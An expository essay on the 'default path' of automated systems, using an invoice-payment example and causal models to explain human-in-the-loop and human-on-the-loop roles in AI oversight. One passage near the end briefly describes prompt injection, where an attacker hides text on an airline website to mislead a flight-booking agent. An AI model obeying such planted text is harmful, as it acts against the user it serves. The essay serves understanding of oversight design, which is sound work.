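# The default behaviour of an automated system when no outside agent intervenes

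## What a default path is, with a worked example

The default path of an automated system is the course it follows when nobody outside it intervenes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the roles people play while AI systems run, reserves the word "default" for what happens without such intervention. For example, a spam filter left alone moves some messages into a folder and deletes them after some weeks, but its user can rescue a message or switch the filter off. The default path shows whether a supervisor has to act to make something happen or to prevent it. It also helps to show whose act or omission made the difference, which matters for responsibility. Lagnado (2024), in *Causal Reasoning*, describes reasoning about causes as a precursor to assigning moral or legal responsibility.

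### One payment system in four versions

A company uses software to pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives, the software checks it against the order and eventually pays it. A clerk in the accounts office also has a role, which the company could arrange in four ways.

- Version A: the software pays only if the clerk approves.
- Version B: the software pays after 30 minutes unless the clerk objects.
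- Version C: the software pays at once, and the clerk reads the log of payments once a week.
- Version D: the software needs the clerk's approval for invoices above €5,000 and pays the others at once.

Suppose the clerk does nothing, because she is ill or thinks a colleague has taken over her queue. In version A, the invoice stays unpaid until somebody notices. In version B, it is paid after half an hour. In version C, it is paid before she could have known about it, and if it was fake, nobody finds out on Friday. In version D, an invoice for €4,800 is paid and one for €5,200 waits. The staff and software are the same in every version, and the company has changed only the rule that connects the clerk to the payment.

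Real offices use rules of this kind. RIT's *AME Approval Workflow Notification Reminders and Timeouts* (2016), a page about the Rochester Institute of Technology's approval software, lists a reminder every three days for an invoice until someone approves it, with no end date, which is version A. For one kind of compensation request, the same software sends reminders after four days, three more and another four, and then cancels the request. UC Santa Barbara gives the approver of an invoice seven days to approve, reject or comment if nobody has to confirm receipt of the goods. If that confirmation has used up the seven days, the approver gets at most three more before the settlement team processes the invoice. The team appears to process it whether or not the approver answers, so this is close to version B, with days in place of minutes.

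*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports Version D. It recommends matching the human role to the stakes, with individual approval only for cases that exceed a set value or involve vulnerable people. It describes approval of every case as the strongest control but also the slowest, and says it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

### Process, output, path and intervention

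A decision process is the series of steps, by machines and sometimes by people, that leads from an input to an output. In version B the steps are the invoice's arrival, the check against the order, the half-hour wait and the payment. The output is what the process delivers and what takes effect, which in the invoice example is the payment. Baum and Laux call any output a decision, including a prediction or a recommendation. The payment order on the clerk's screen in version A is not yet an output, because nothing happens until she approves it.

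An execution path is one complete way the steps can unfold. Version B has several. The half hour may run out and the software may pay, the clerk may object in the twelfth minute, or the finance director may freeze all payments for the day. An intervention is an act by an outside agent that stops, changes or overrides the process or its output. An outside agent is a person or system that is not part of the process but may act on it. The objection and the freeze are interventions, so the default path in version B is the one that ends in payment.

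A person who watches a system without acting on it has not intervened. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risks and decides what to do, which can include doing nothing. If a clerk studies a version B invoice and lets it go, the software follows the same path as if no one had looked at it.

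In version A, the clerk's approval is a step in the process, not an intervention, so the default path includes it. If she never answers, the system follows its no-response path, which is what it does when a person it is waiting for stays silent. The two paths are easy to confuse because "what happens if the clerk does nothing" could describe either. In versions B and C, the system simply follows the default path if she stays silent.

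Baum and Laux find versions A and B at adjacent levels of the scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which measures how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the human does not respond, the computer therefore does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

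### A causal model of the clerk and the payment

Each invoice goes one way only, so a claim about what would have happened otherwise needs some method behind it. A common one is the causal model, a set of variables with equations that give how each depends on the others. Version A needs two variables and one equation. Let K be 1 if the clerk approves and 0 if she does not, and let P be 1 if the company has paid by the end of the day and 0 if it has not. The equation is

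P = K.

The equals sign works in one direction. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) compares it to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the left and not the reverse. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading, but pushing the needle up does not raise the pressure. Likewise, if the bank sends the money by mistake, that does not cause the clerk to approve it.

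Suppose that on Tuesday the clerk approved an invoice and the software paid it, so K = 1 and P = 1. To find out what would have happened without her approval, we set K to 0 by hand, leave the equation unchanged and work out P. The result is 0, so the payment depended on her approval. Lawyers call this comparison the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred but for the act.

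Version B has an equally short equation. Let O be 1 if the clerk objects and 0 if she does not. Then

P = 1 − O.

A silent clerk puts a zero into either equation. In version A the result is 0 and in version B it is 1.

The but-for test has a known weakness when either of two causes would be enough. If a payment needs approval from only one of two clerks and both approve, removing either approval alone changes nothing, so neither seems to have caused the payment. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the same problem with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started alone. The remedy they describe, which Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is roughly to treat one cause as absent and then check whether the outcome depends on the other.

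When a variable has its own equation, setting it by hand also requires removing that equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With everything on high, the meat comes out well done. To see what would have happened with a low flame, we replace the equation for the flame with "low" and solve the rest. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still high, because setting a variable by hand can change its effects but not its causes.

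This is also the difference between seeing and doing. In Lagnado's example, a person who sees the lights on in a house infers that someone is home, but a person who switches them on can't infer that from the lights. An auditor who finds an unpaid invoice in version A can infer, if everything else worked, that the clerk did not approve it. If the auditor blocked the payment herself, the missing payment is not evidence of whether the clerk approved the invoice.

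Causal modellers call this setting by hand an "intervention", but the term covers more than an overseer's act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside in the right way, and it need not involve human action. Lightning that destroys the payment server could count as an intervention for a modeller, even though it is not an act of oversight.

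If one model is to cover all four versions, the clerk variable needs three values: approves, refuses and stays silent. With only two, "does not approve" would cover both refusal and silence. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar point with a stuck front door. To explain whether the door opens, a model needs only two values for the owner's action, a solid push or no solid push. If any push also trips a burglar alarm, and the model has to cover that too, it needs three: no push, a normal push and a solid push.

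| Has the company paid by the end of the day? | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D, up to €5,000 | Version D, above €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clerk does nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clerk objects | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Versions A and B differ only in the middle row. On a day when the clerk answers every invoice promptly, both produce the same list of payments, so a manager could not tell from it which version the company runs.

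In version C the answer is the same in every row. Modellers leave out of an equation any variable that makes no difference to the result, so the clerk does not appear in this one. She may still find an error on Friday and ask for the money back, or have the software's settings changed, but that calls for a separate variable with a later date. Halpern and Hitchcock show why with a camper who will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. With a single variable for "fire", the equations are circular and have no solution. Using one variable for May and another for June solves the problem. The invoice example likewise needs separate variables for "paid on Monday" and "recovered the following week". Baum and Laux also treat periodic review of logs as a way to correct the system's future behaviour, which comes too late for the decision already made.

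Every such model also rests on assumptions. The equations for the grill hold only if there is enough oxygen for a flame, and those for version B only if the server is running and there is money in the account. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. Once a modeller has chosen them, though, which equations are right is a matter of fact that anyone can check. For example, the company can leave a test invoice unanswered for an hour and look at the bank balance.

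### Other things called "default"

In software, a default is the preset value of a setting, which holds until a user changes it. The 30-minute wait in version B may well be a default in this sense, set by the vendor and adjustable by the company to, say, 120 minutes. A default path, however, is the course of events a system follows when no outsider intervenes. Preset values help shape that path, but a company that has changed all of them still has a default path.

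In law, a default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, unlike a mandatory rule, which they can't change by agreement. Suppose a contract gives no payment date, so a default rule fills the gap by making payment due 30 days after the invoice. The rule fixes what the company owes and when, but it doesn't make the payment. If the company runs version A and the clerk is away for six weeks, the invoice is still unpaid on day 31 and the company is in breach.

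People also say "by default" when they mean "usually". Halpern and Hitchcock list statistical frequency as one of several meanings that "default" and "normality" can have in reasoning about causes, along with moral obligations, social conventions and what is typical of a kind. Theories of causation also distinguish a variable's default value, the state it keeps if left alone, from a deviant value, which departs from it. The most frequent outcome can easily differ from the default path. Suppose a strict clerk in version B objects to 70 of every 100 invoices. Most invoices then go unpaid, and anyone judging by the records would call refusal the normal result. Payment is still the default path, because all 100 invoices would be paid if the clerk stayed home.

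## Default as what happens when no outsider intervenes

Researchers use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different jobs. Baum and Laux mention an annotator who labels training examples whenever a learning system is unsure, and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The annotator does part of the work, while the manager may never do anything. Baum and Laux want a separate term for each role, and they use the notion of a default to distinguish the two.

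Their paper came out in March 2026, and they have since revised it. The revised version defines the default in the main text. A new paragraph about people who watch a system and leave it alone explains why the definition of a human in the loop includes the word "effectively".

They define the default as the execution path, or "causal chain manifestation", that unfolds when "no agent external to the primary process intervenes". This condition applies only to outsiders, so software that pays a forged invoice because nobody stopped it has followed its default path.

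Baum and Laux also describe the default as the path the system follows without any corrective human action, which differs slightly from the main definition. Suppose the company's bank runs a fraud filter that blocks a payment in version B. The payment has left its default path under the main definition, because the filter is an outside agent, but not under the second description, because no human corrected anything. The main definition works better here, since another firm's software interrupted the payment.

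### A person the process cannot do without

With "execution path" in place of the longer term, Baum and Laux's Definition 1 comes to this:

> A person H is a human in the loop of a decision process P if and only if (and if so, because) no execution path of P can effectively produce an output unless H contributes.

They call such a person "constitutive" of the decision and compare her to a gate. The clerk in version A fits this description because no payment leaves the company until she approves it.

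Whether someone is a human in the loop depends on the process being described. For example, a judge may read a software estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, then decide on parole or a sentence. She is in the loop for that decision but not for the calculation of the risk score, which the software finishes before she sees it. The claim that a system "has a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it names the process.

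H's contribution has to be an event in the chain that leads to the output, so mere involvement is not enough. If the clerk in version A asks a colleague about an invoice but could have decided without him, the colleague is not in the loop. Even so, "contribution" could cover too many people. The company pays nothing unless a supplier sends an invoice, and it could not pay through this software if nobody had written it. Baum and Laux exclude the programmer by limiting their definitions to the time when the system is operating. The supplier is excluded if the process begins when the invoice arrives, because he has already done his part.

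The strictest words in Definition 1 are "no execution path". If either of two clerks can approve an invoice, neither meets the definition, because the other could approve it instead, even though the software never pays without a human. Definition 1 is about a single human, so it needs adjusting before it can be applied to a shared queue. One remedy is to treat the accounts desk as the contributor and check whether any payment goes out without the desk's approval.

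Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop if an output can't take effect without that person's sign-off, however routine the signature. The word "effectively" makes this clear for cases like version A, where the software prepares a complete payment order before the clerk sees it and someone could argue that the software has already made the decision and the clerk merely endorses it.

The bracketed words "and if so, because" add an explanation. An ordinary "if and only if" guarantees only that two things always go together. Suppose the company gives a blue badge to everyone whose approval a payment needs, and to nobody else. Then an employee is in the loop if and only if she has a blue badge, but the badge doesn't put her there. Under the definition with "because", she is in the loop because the output depends on her, not because of her job title or the label on a button.

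### A person who can step in

Definition 2 covers the human on the loop:

A person H is a human on the loop of P if and only if every default path of P effectively produces an output, but there is also an execution path on which H intervenes and so prevents, changes or overrides either P itself or the output that would otherwise have come about. When these conditions hold, they are the reason H counts as a human on the loop.

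Baum and Laux call this role "corrective" and compare the person to a switch that can redirect the process but isn't needed to keep it running. In their example, a safety operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong, but the robots keep picking items whether or not she is looking.

The first half of the definition concerns the process and does not mention H. It requires every default path, on which no outsider intervenes, to end in an output that takes effect. If the server crashes halfway through a payment in version B and nobody has touched it, a default path has ended without an output. Taken literally, the definition would prevent anyone from being on the loop of a system that sometimes crashes, so it presumably covers only paths on which the system works as built. Version D also fails this half if all its invoices count as one process, since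 the large ones wait for the clerk.

The second half requires only that someone be able to intervene. A clerk in version B who has not objected in ten years is still on the loop, as long as an objection would work. To count as a human overseer in Baum and Laux's terms, she would also have to be prepared and in a position to reduce risks.

The delayed review in version C fits Definition 2 only because the definition ends with "or P itself", which covers changes to the process. The clerk can't prevent any payment in the log, only have the settings changed for later ones. Baum and Laux count this kind of review as a role on the loop.

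The clerk is therefore in the loop in version A and on the loop in versions B and C, though she may not be able to tell from her screen which role she has. Confirmation is one of the corrective acts on Baum and Laux's list, so the company could give the version B clerk a "confirm" button that looks just like the "approve" button in version A. In both versions the company pays after she presses the button, so they differ only in what happens if she doesn't press it.

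### What goes wrong without a default

Unlike Definition 1, Definition 2 includes default paths. A few attempts to remove the word "default" from Definition 2 show why it is necessary.

Deleting "default" leaves the requirement that every execution path produce an output. The clerk in version B could then never be on the loop, because she can stop a payment by objecting, and that path produces no output.

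A weaker requirement would be that some execution path produces an output. This would include her, but it would also include the clerk from version A, since the company pays if that clerk approves and doesn't if she refuses. Versions A and B would then belong to the same class.

A better attempt at a definition requires some path to produce an output without H's contribution, which separates A from B. But suppose that in version A the finance director can also pay a supplier by hand in an emergency. One path now ends in payment without the clerk, so this definition would put her on the loop. Yet if all outsiders stay inactive, the company still pays nobody without her approval, because the emergency payment depends on another outsider, the finance director. To exclude such cases, a definition has to assume that all outsiders stay inactive at once, which is what Baum and Laux mean by the default.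 Their definition would need this idea even if it didn't use the word.

The emergency power also causes a problem for Definition 1, which, read literally, covers every execution path. The definition then no longer applies to the clerk in version A once the director can pay without her, although her daily work is the same. Other passages in the paper suggest that the definition covers only default paths. Baum and Laux describe the human in the loop as a necessary link in the default chain, and a footnote has "default" in brackets where it describes which paths the definitions cover. On that reading, the clerk stays in the loop whatever the director is allowed to do.

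*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise account of human roles without a default, but it groups the cases differently. It describes a system with a human in it as an oracle machine, an idealised computer that at certain points submits a question, receives an answer from outside, in this case from the human, and carries on. The classification depends on whether an answer can affect the result. A question is a "real query" when the computation forks and the branches do not all lead to the same possible outputs. The option of stopping the machine with no output doesn't count.

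This gives three main arrangements. In "trivial monitoring", the human faces no real query and can only let the machine finish or stop it, as when a driver accepts or rejects a single route from a route planner. In "endpoint action", there is one real query, at the very end, and the answer becomes the output, as when the driver chooses among several finished routes. In "involved interaction", there are several real queries, possibly with no fixed limit, as when the driver takes part in the planning from the start.

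By this measure the clerks in versions A and B have the same role. Each can let a payment through or stop it but cannot change what the software would pay, so both are trivial monitors. Chiodo and colleagues write that what prompted the human input does not affect the computation, although it matters when evaluating safety. They also equate trivial monitoring with a role on the loop in which the human can only stop the process. They would therefore put the version A clerk on the loop, whereas Baum and Laux put her in the loop.

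Their scheme is better than Definition 1 at showing how much a person shapes the result. A clerk who chooses which of three budgets to charge has more influence than one who can only approve or refuse, but Definition 1 treats both as gates. However, their scheme does not show whether the company pays when the clerk is ill, because an oracle machine always receives an answer instantly. To represent silence, a modeller has to add it as another possible answer and specify what the machine does next.

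### Roles in the process and roles in one payment

In a footnote, Baum and Laux separate a person's role in a process from her role in a single output. She has a role in an output if her contribution was a necessary part of the path that produced it. Someone in the loop of a process therefore has a role in every output, while someone on the loop has a role only in the outputs that her interventions have shaped.

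Suppose the clerk in version B can correct invoices as well as object to them. In one week the software handles 200 invoices, and she corrects the amount on six. Those six payments would have been different without her, so she was necessary for each of them. The other 194 would have gone out the same either way. The clerk in version A was necessary for all 200, including those she approved with little scrutiny.

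The two roles can look alike in practice. An observer who sees the clerk correct an amount can't tell whether she is in the loop or on it unless he also knows what happens to the invoices she leaves alone.

The footnote fits corrections better than objections. If the clerk stops a payment altogether, the process may produce no output, so she can't have been necessary for one. Baum and Laux's main text avoids this problem by referring more broadly to the outcome of an intervention, which would include an unpaid invoice. The problem also disappears if the software sends the supplier a rejection notice, which is an output.

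In version C, a payment the clerk finds in the log never required her to act, because she acts only after it has gone through.

### Watching and rightly doing nothing

A good supervisor of a reliable system will mostly watch and leave it alone. According to Baum and Laux, whether she contributes to the result depends on whether the output needs her endorsement. If it does, she is in the loop, and even her routine approval is a contribution. If it doesn't, her decision to leave the output alone makes no causal difference to it, and the system follows its default path.

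A small extension of the causal model for version B shows how watching can be useful and still make no difference. Let F be 1 if an invoice is a forgery and 0 if it is genuine. Let W be 1 if the clerk is watching and 0 if she is away. Assume that while she watches she objects to every forgery and to nothing else. She then objects only if both F and W are 1, so O = F × W. Since the company pays unless she objects,

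P = 1 − F × W.

For a genuine invoice, F is 0, so P is 1 whether or not she watches. For a forged one, F is 1, so P = 1 − W, and the company pays only if she is not watching.

The company paid two genuine invoices, one while she watched and one while she was at the dentist, at the same speed and for the same reason. The payments differ only in what would have happened if the invoices had been forged. Baum and Laux call this a difference in the output's "modal profile", meaning what would have been true of it under other circumstances. They add that watching also certifies the output and makes up a large part of effective oversight. They leave the value of watching to the norms that apply to overseers, because their definitions classify people only by what they contribute to an output.

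A clerk who watches a genuine invoice and lets it go makes no causal difference compared with a clerk who is away, but she does make one compared with a clerk who objects. In version B the payment equation was P = 1 − O, so the company would not have paid if she had objected. By the but-for test, the payment therefore depended on her silence, just as it depended on the silence of the clerk at the dentist.

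Baum and Laux compare what happened with what would have happened had the clerk been away, which is reasonable for finding out whether anyone diverted the process from its default path. But the comparison gives an awkward result when a clerk recognises a forged invoice and lets it through. The company pays just as it would have in her absence, so by this comparison she too has made no causal difference. Most people would still blame her, and they would need a reason other than her effect on the default path.

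### Laux's earlier split

Before the 2026 paper, Laux (2023) used the contrast between constitutive and corrective roles to sort human overseers into two degrees in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. First-degree overseers have "counterfactual influence", meaning they could have changed the initial output. They include doctors and judges who weigh an AI system's prediction, and content moderators at Meta when the decision to remove a post depends on their judgement. Second-degree overseers act after the initial output, through reviews, audits or appeals. For example, in 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, restored a Facebook post that a partly automated system had removed.

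Developers were hard to place in this scheme. Someone has to decide how likely fraud must be before a system rejects a card payment, and a different threshold would lead to different rejections. That person therefore has counterfactual influence on every later result, even though no human judges individual payments once the system is running. Laux listed AI development with an asterisk to show that it should be included or left out case by case.

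In 2026 the test is whether there would have been an output without the person, rather than whether she could have changed it. This test is stricter and gives a clear answer for version B, where the older one does not. Under the older test, the clerk's degree of oversight depends on what counts as the initial output. If it is the payment, she can change it, so she is a first-degree overseer like the clerk in version A. If it is the software's decision to pay, which the software may have made half an hour earlier, she comes in afterwards and is a second-degree overseer. Under Definition 2 she is on the loop either way, because the company pays if she stays away and she can prevent the payment.

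The same change affects the moderators. Under the older test, only their ability to change the initial decision about a post mattered. Under the newer one, it also matters what happens to a flagged post that no moderator opens. If the system removes such posts automatically and moderators can only stop or reverse the removal, they are on the loop. If the system removes nothing until a moderator decides, they are in the loop for removals.

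Laux used "oversight" for both degrees, but he and Baum now reserve it for people with a corrective role. How the developer is classified also depends less on case-by-case judgement. The definitions exclude design choices made before the system goes into operation. A person is on the loop if they set limits for a system in use and can revise them based on how it behaves.

### "No outsider acts" and "no human acts"

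The clerk in version A belongs to the process, so the default path there is not the same as what happens if nobody does anything. Baum and Laux do not discuss this difference, which is an inference from their definitions. With no outsider involved, the clerk may approve the invoice, refuse it or stay silent. The definition of the default does not specify which she does, or what the software does if she never answers, so the company has to design the no-response path separately.

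"No outsider acts" and "no human acts" are thus two conditions, and they can lead to different results:

| | No outsider acts | No human acts |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | The company pays if the clerk approves | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Version A, with cancellation after two weeks | The company pays if the clerk approves in time | The software cancels the invoice |
| Version B | The company pays after 30 minutes | The company pays after 30 minutes |
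| Version C | The company pays at once | The company pays at once |

The two kinds of version A differ only when the clerk is silent. A description of how they work when she does her job would not distinguish them, so a supplier might not learn about the cancellation rule until the clerk falls ill.

An outside agent need not be a person. If the bank's fraud filter blocks a payment in version B while the whole office is asleep, the filter is an outside agent that has taken the payment off its default path.

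The no-response path also helps decide whether the clerk belongs to the process. Definition 1 depends on what happens without her contribution, which for a clerk who approves invoices means what happens when she doesn't respond. Suppose the company changes version A so that the software pays after two weeks without an answer. The clerk's screen and button are the same, but the company can now pay without her approval. She has moved from in the loop to on the loop, and payment is now the default.

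Cancellation is harder to classify. The Rochester Institute of Technology's software, for example, cancels one kind of compensation request after several unanswered reminders. If only an approved request counts as an output, the approver is in the loop, because the process produces no output without her. If a cancellation also counts, the process produces an output even when she doesn't respond, so she no longer meets Definition 1. She is then on the loop of a process that refuses requests by default, and she intervenes by approving a request.

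## Which agents are outside the process, and what counts as intervening

The default path leaves out anything that outside agents might do, so we have to decide who is outside before we can identify it. That depends on which process we are describing, as it did for the judge and the risk score. Baum and Laux give the example of a partly self-driving car whose driver has three roles. The car changes lanes only if she confirms, so she is in the loop for lane changes. It chooses its own route around traffic unless she overrides it, so she is on the loop for routing. In an emergency it brakes by itself, faster than she could react. If she can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within legal limits, she has a corrective role in braking too, but only in advance.

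Suppose she sits still on a motorway for an hour. The car takes a detour and brakes for an obstacle, but presumably it never changes lanes.

### Moving the boundary of the invoice process

The boundary of a single process can also move. Take version B of the invoice software, which pays after 30 minutes unless the clerk objects, and add the clerk's manager. She sees the same queue and always freezes payments to suppliers with whom the company has a dispute. Let M be 1 if she freezes a payment and 0 if she doesn't, and let D be 1 if there is a dispute and 0 if there isn't. With O for the clerk's objection, as before,

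P = (1 − O) × (1 − M), and M = D.

An invoice arrives from a supplier in dispute, so D = 1. The clerk stays silent, so O = 0. If the process consists only of the software's steps, the manager is outside it. To find the default path, we replace her equation with M = 0, which gives P = 1. The default is payment, and her freeze is an intervention. But if the process is the accounts office's handling of invoices, which includes the manager, her equation stays, so M = 1 and P = 0. The default is then non-payment, and nobody has intervened.

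Both descriptions are of the same office, but the first assumes that the manager does nothing and the second that she does her job. The finance director, who is planning for the manager's holiday, needs the first because it shows that the software would pay the supplier in her absence. The supplier wants to know whether the money will come, so it needs the second.

The wider boundary also affects the clerk. Under Definition 2, a person is on the loop only if every default path ends in an output, and one path here ends in a frozen payment. Unless a freeze counts as an output, the clerk is no longer on the loop, even though she can still object to any payment.

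Published frameworks draw the boundary in different places. The ISO/IEC specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) adopts a definition of a complete system that includes the personnel needed to operate and support it, so both the clerk and her manager could be inside the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* goes by people's assigned tasks, separating a "task layer", which does the work, from an "oversight layer", which monitors it. In its hospital example, the clinicians who review an AI tool's findings on a brain scan and decide on treatment are in the task layer, while the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is in the oversight layer. By that standard, the manager is outside if the company has assigned her to watch for bad payments, but not if she merely happens to look at the queue.

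### Programs, users and intruders

Outside agents can be programs, like the bank's fraud filter. A supervising program that belongs to the company itself is harder to classify. One example is a duplicate checker that halts the payment software before it pays the same invoice twice. Baum and Laux don't discuss such programs, but ISO/IEC's controllability specification does. It treats a controllable AI system as a combination of two systems, one for the AI work and one for control, and counts the control system as an external agent. By that definition, the duplicate checker would be outside even if the vendor sold both programs in one package, and the default path for a duplicate invoice would be a second payment.

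The standards bodies' vocabulary is less helpful here. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) calls a system "automated" if it functions without *human* intervention under specified conditions, and "autonomous" if it can change its own goal or intended use without *external* intervention, control or oversight. Its list of AI terms has no entry for "intervention". When the duplicate checker halts a payment at night, there has been external intervention in the software's run but no human intervention.

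There can be good reasons to put the checker outside the process. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) discusses AI agents, programs that receive a goal and work out the steps themselves. Proving that an agent will never choose a harmful step may be impossible in practice, because the proof would have to cover every plan the agent might devise. Foster therefore recommends a small, trusted mechanism outside the part that makes the plans, such as a spending cap, to block harmful actions whatever the agent proposes. An engineer who wants to know how much depends on the cap should treat it as an outside agent and look at what would happen without it. A supplier to the company using the agent will never deal with the agent uncapped, so for the supplier the cap is part of how the company pays.

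Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon and, while it is searching, adds that she can't leave before nine. The agent didn't ask about departure times and would have booked the 6.40 flight without her second message, so that message is an intervention and the default path ends with the 6.40 booking. If the agent had stopped to ask, her answer would be a step in the process. We could also treat the whole conversation as the process, in which case both of her messages are steps in it.

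The agent may not distinguish her message from other text. As Foster explains, agents interpret web pages and emails with the same machinery they use for their user's instructions, so nothing in their structure separates an observation from a command. Attackers exploit this with "prompt injection", planting text that redirects an agent. Foster thinks the lasting question is which observations have the authority to change an agent's goals or plans.

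Suppose an attacker hides text on an airline's website that misleads a software agent booking a flight. If he did this before the traveller asked for the flight, he has not intervened, because he did nothing while the process was running. The agent found the page during its ordinary work, so its error is part of its default behaviour. An attacker who breaks into the agent's computer during the search and changes the passenger's name has intervened. An engineer could therefore discover the first weakness by leaving the agent alone with a bad page, but that test would not reveal the second.

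Intruders are also a problem for Definition 2. Read literally, it counts a capable intruder as a human on the loop, because he can intervene and change the output. Baum and Laux presumably don't intend this, since they describe the role as supervisory or corrective. ISO/IEC avoids the problem by defining a controller as an *authorized* human or another external agent. The simplest fix is to accept that any outsider can take a process off its default path, but count only authorized people as humans on the loop.

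### One person in two roles

In Baum and Laux's example, the driver must choose the destination because the car can't set or change it without her. She can also take over if the automatic driving fails. She is therefore in the loop for choosing the destination and on the loop for the driving. Baum and Laux insist that the two roles stay distinct even when one person holds both.

This means that whether a person is outside the process must depend on what she does, not on who she is. Suppose the clerk in version A also has a switch that shuts down the software. Her approvals and refusals are steps in the process, but using the switch is an intervention. To work out the default path, we assume that she keeps deciding about invoices but doesn't use the switch.

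Baum and Laux expect an overseer who also helps to run the process to know it well but to lose some of the critical distance that oversight requires. They mention conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. A clerk who approved a bad invoice, for instance, has a reason not to look for it when checking invoices later.

They offer two remedies but admit that neither removes the tension. First, a company can add an independent person at another level of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three levels: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the AI system's performance across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. If the clerk has to be both operator and real-time overseer, someone else can at least review the pattern of her approvals. Second, the company can design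 the software to show her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

### Cutting the power, withdrawing support and asking questions

A technician who unplugs the payment server intervenes in the process itself, even if she does not mean to. An electrician who cuts the power to repair a lift, unaware that the server is on the same circuit, also takes the payments off their default path. In both cases the invoices stay unpaid. A storm that brings down the power line has the same effect, but it does not count as an intervention because a storm is not an agent.

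ISO/IEC makes a related distinction among the ways a system can change state. An outsider can use an operation the system provides for this, the system can change by itself when certain conditions hold, or an external event can force the change. The storm is clearly a forced change, and the electrician's action may be one too.

Withdrawing support is harder to classify. Suppose the system runs on a rented server and the finance office stops paying the rent. On the first of the month the system stops sending payments, although nobody has touched the software. On a strict reading of "no outsider acts", this is the default path, because paying the rent is an outside act. But supplying electricity and network access would also be outside acts on that reading, so every automated system would have the same default path, which is to stop. Definition 1 has a similar problem. No payment can go out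 without the engineers who keep the power station running, yet nobody would say that they are in the loop when an invoice is paid.

Baum and Laux don't address this, but their definitions need some outside contributions to count as background, which we hold constant while we imagine the outsiders inactive. One option is to include whatever support is in place when the process starts and is due to continue. Ending that support is then an outside change, even though it consists of not doing something. Stating how long the process lasts also helps. If the office has paid the rent until the end of the month, a payment that takes half an hour on the tenth doesn't depend on the next instalment. "Paying our suppliers this year" does, so the description of that process should specify whether the rent is background or one of the steps. Machines designed to stop when an operator's signal ceases are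 a special case because the designer has decided in advance what happens when the signal lapses.

A question can also be an intervention, depending on its effect. If the manager asks the clerk in version B whether the company has used a supplier before, and the half hour runs out while they talk, the company pays as it would have anyway. ISO/IEC treats observing a system's state and controlling it as separate activities, and her question is observation. But if the software stops the clock whenever someone raises a query, the same question delays the payment and is an intervention. In version A, the question might lead the clerk to refuse. Baum and Laux list the human in the loop as a possible target of intervention, along with that person's tools, the AI system, the organisation around the process and the output before it takes effect. A question typed to an AI agent may also change what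 the agent does next, because the agent may treat it as an instruction.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* uses a broader definition, which counts flagging a case or escalating a decision as an intervention by itself. This is reasonable for describing an overseer's job, because a junior employee may have no power to do more, but the process stays on its default path if nobody reads the flag.

### A narrower meaning of intervention

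*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines intervention much more narrowly, as a temporary change to an automated process, which then resumes. In one example, a driver sees small children approaching, pauses the automatic parking and lets it continue once they have passed. She could also take the wheel for a while, or change a setting for this one manoeuvre. Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require, the highest being the management of several processes that affect one another. He bases the ranking on a theory of how people plan their actions rather than on experiments.

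Herrmann does not count an emergency stop as an intervention, because it ends the process. Nor does he count a permanent change of settings, which he calls reconfiguration. His example is a truck's brake assistant, which can brake needlessly when cars join the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch it off in these situations and forget to switch it on again. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time and signals when it is active again.

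| Does it count as an intervention? | Baum and Laux | Herrmann | *Keeping an Eye on AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting to one payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutting the software down for good | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raising a threshold for a week | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raising a threshold for good | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flagging an invoice for a colleague | Only if it changes something | Only if it changes something for a time | Yes |

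The broader meaning is better for finding out who can prevent harm, since someone who can shut a system down has more power than someone who can only pause it. But Herrmann's distinction between intervention and reconfiguration is still useful because it separates departing from the default from changing it. If the clerk objects to one payment, the software will still treat the next invoice as it always has. The driver who forgets the brake assistant has changed what his truck will do by default on every later journey, probably without knowing it.

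### Before, during and after a decision

Baum and Laux divide interventions by timing. In the synchronous mode, a person can act before a particular output takes effect. The weekly log review in version C is asynchronous, because it can affect only later cases. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits, such as the system's permissions, before it operates.

The first distinction doesn't depend on how much time passes. If the company held every payment for a month and the clerk reviewed them all on the last day, her review would still be synchronous, since no money would have left. A review one minute after an instant payment is asynchronous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, applies the same test to requests for permission. If an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is notification rather than control.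 According to the survey, timing also affects what a person can notice. A user who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step.

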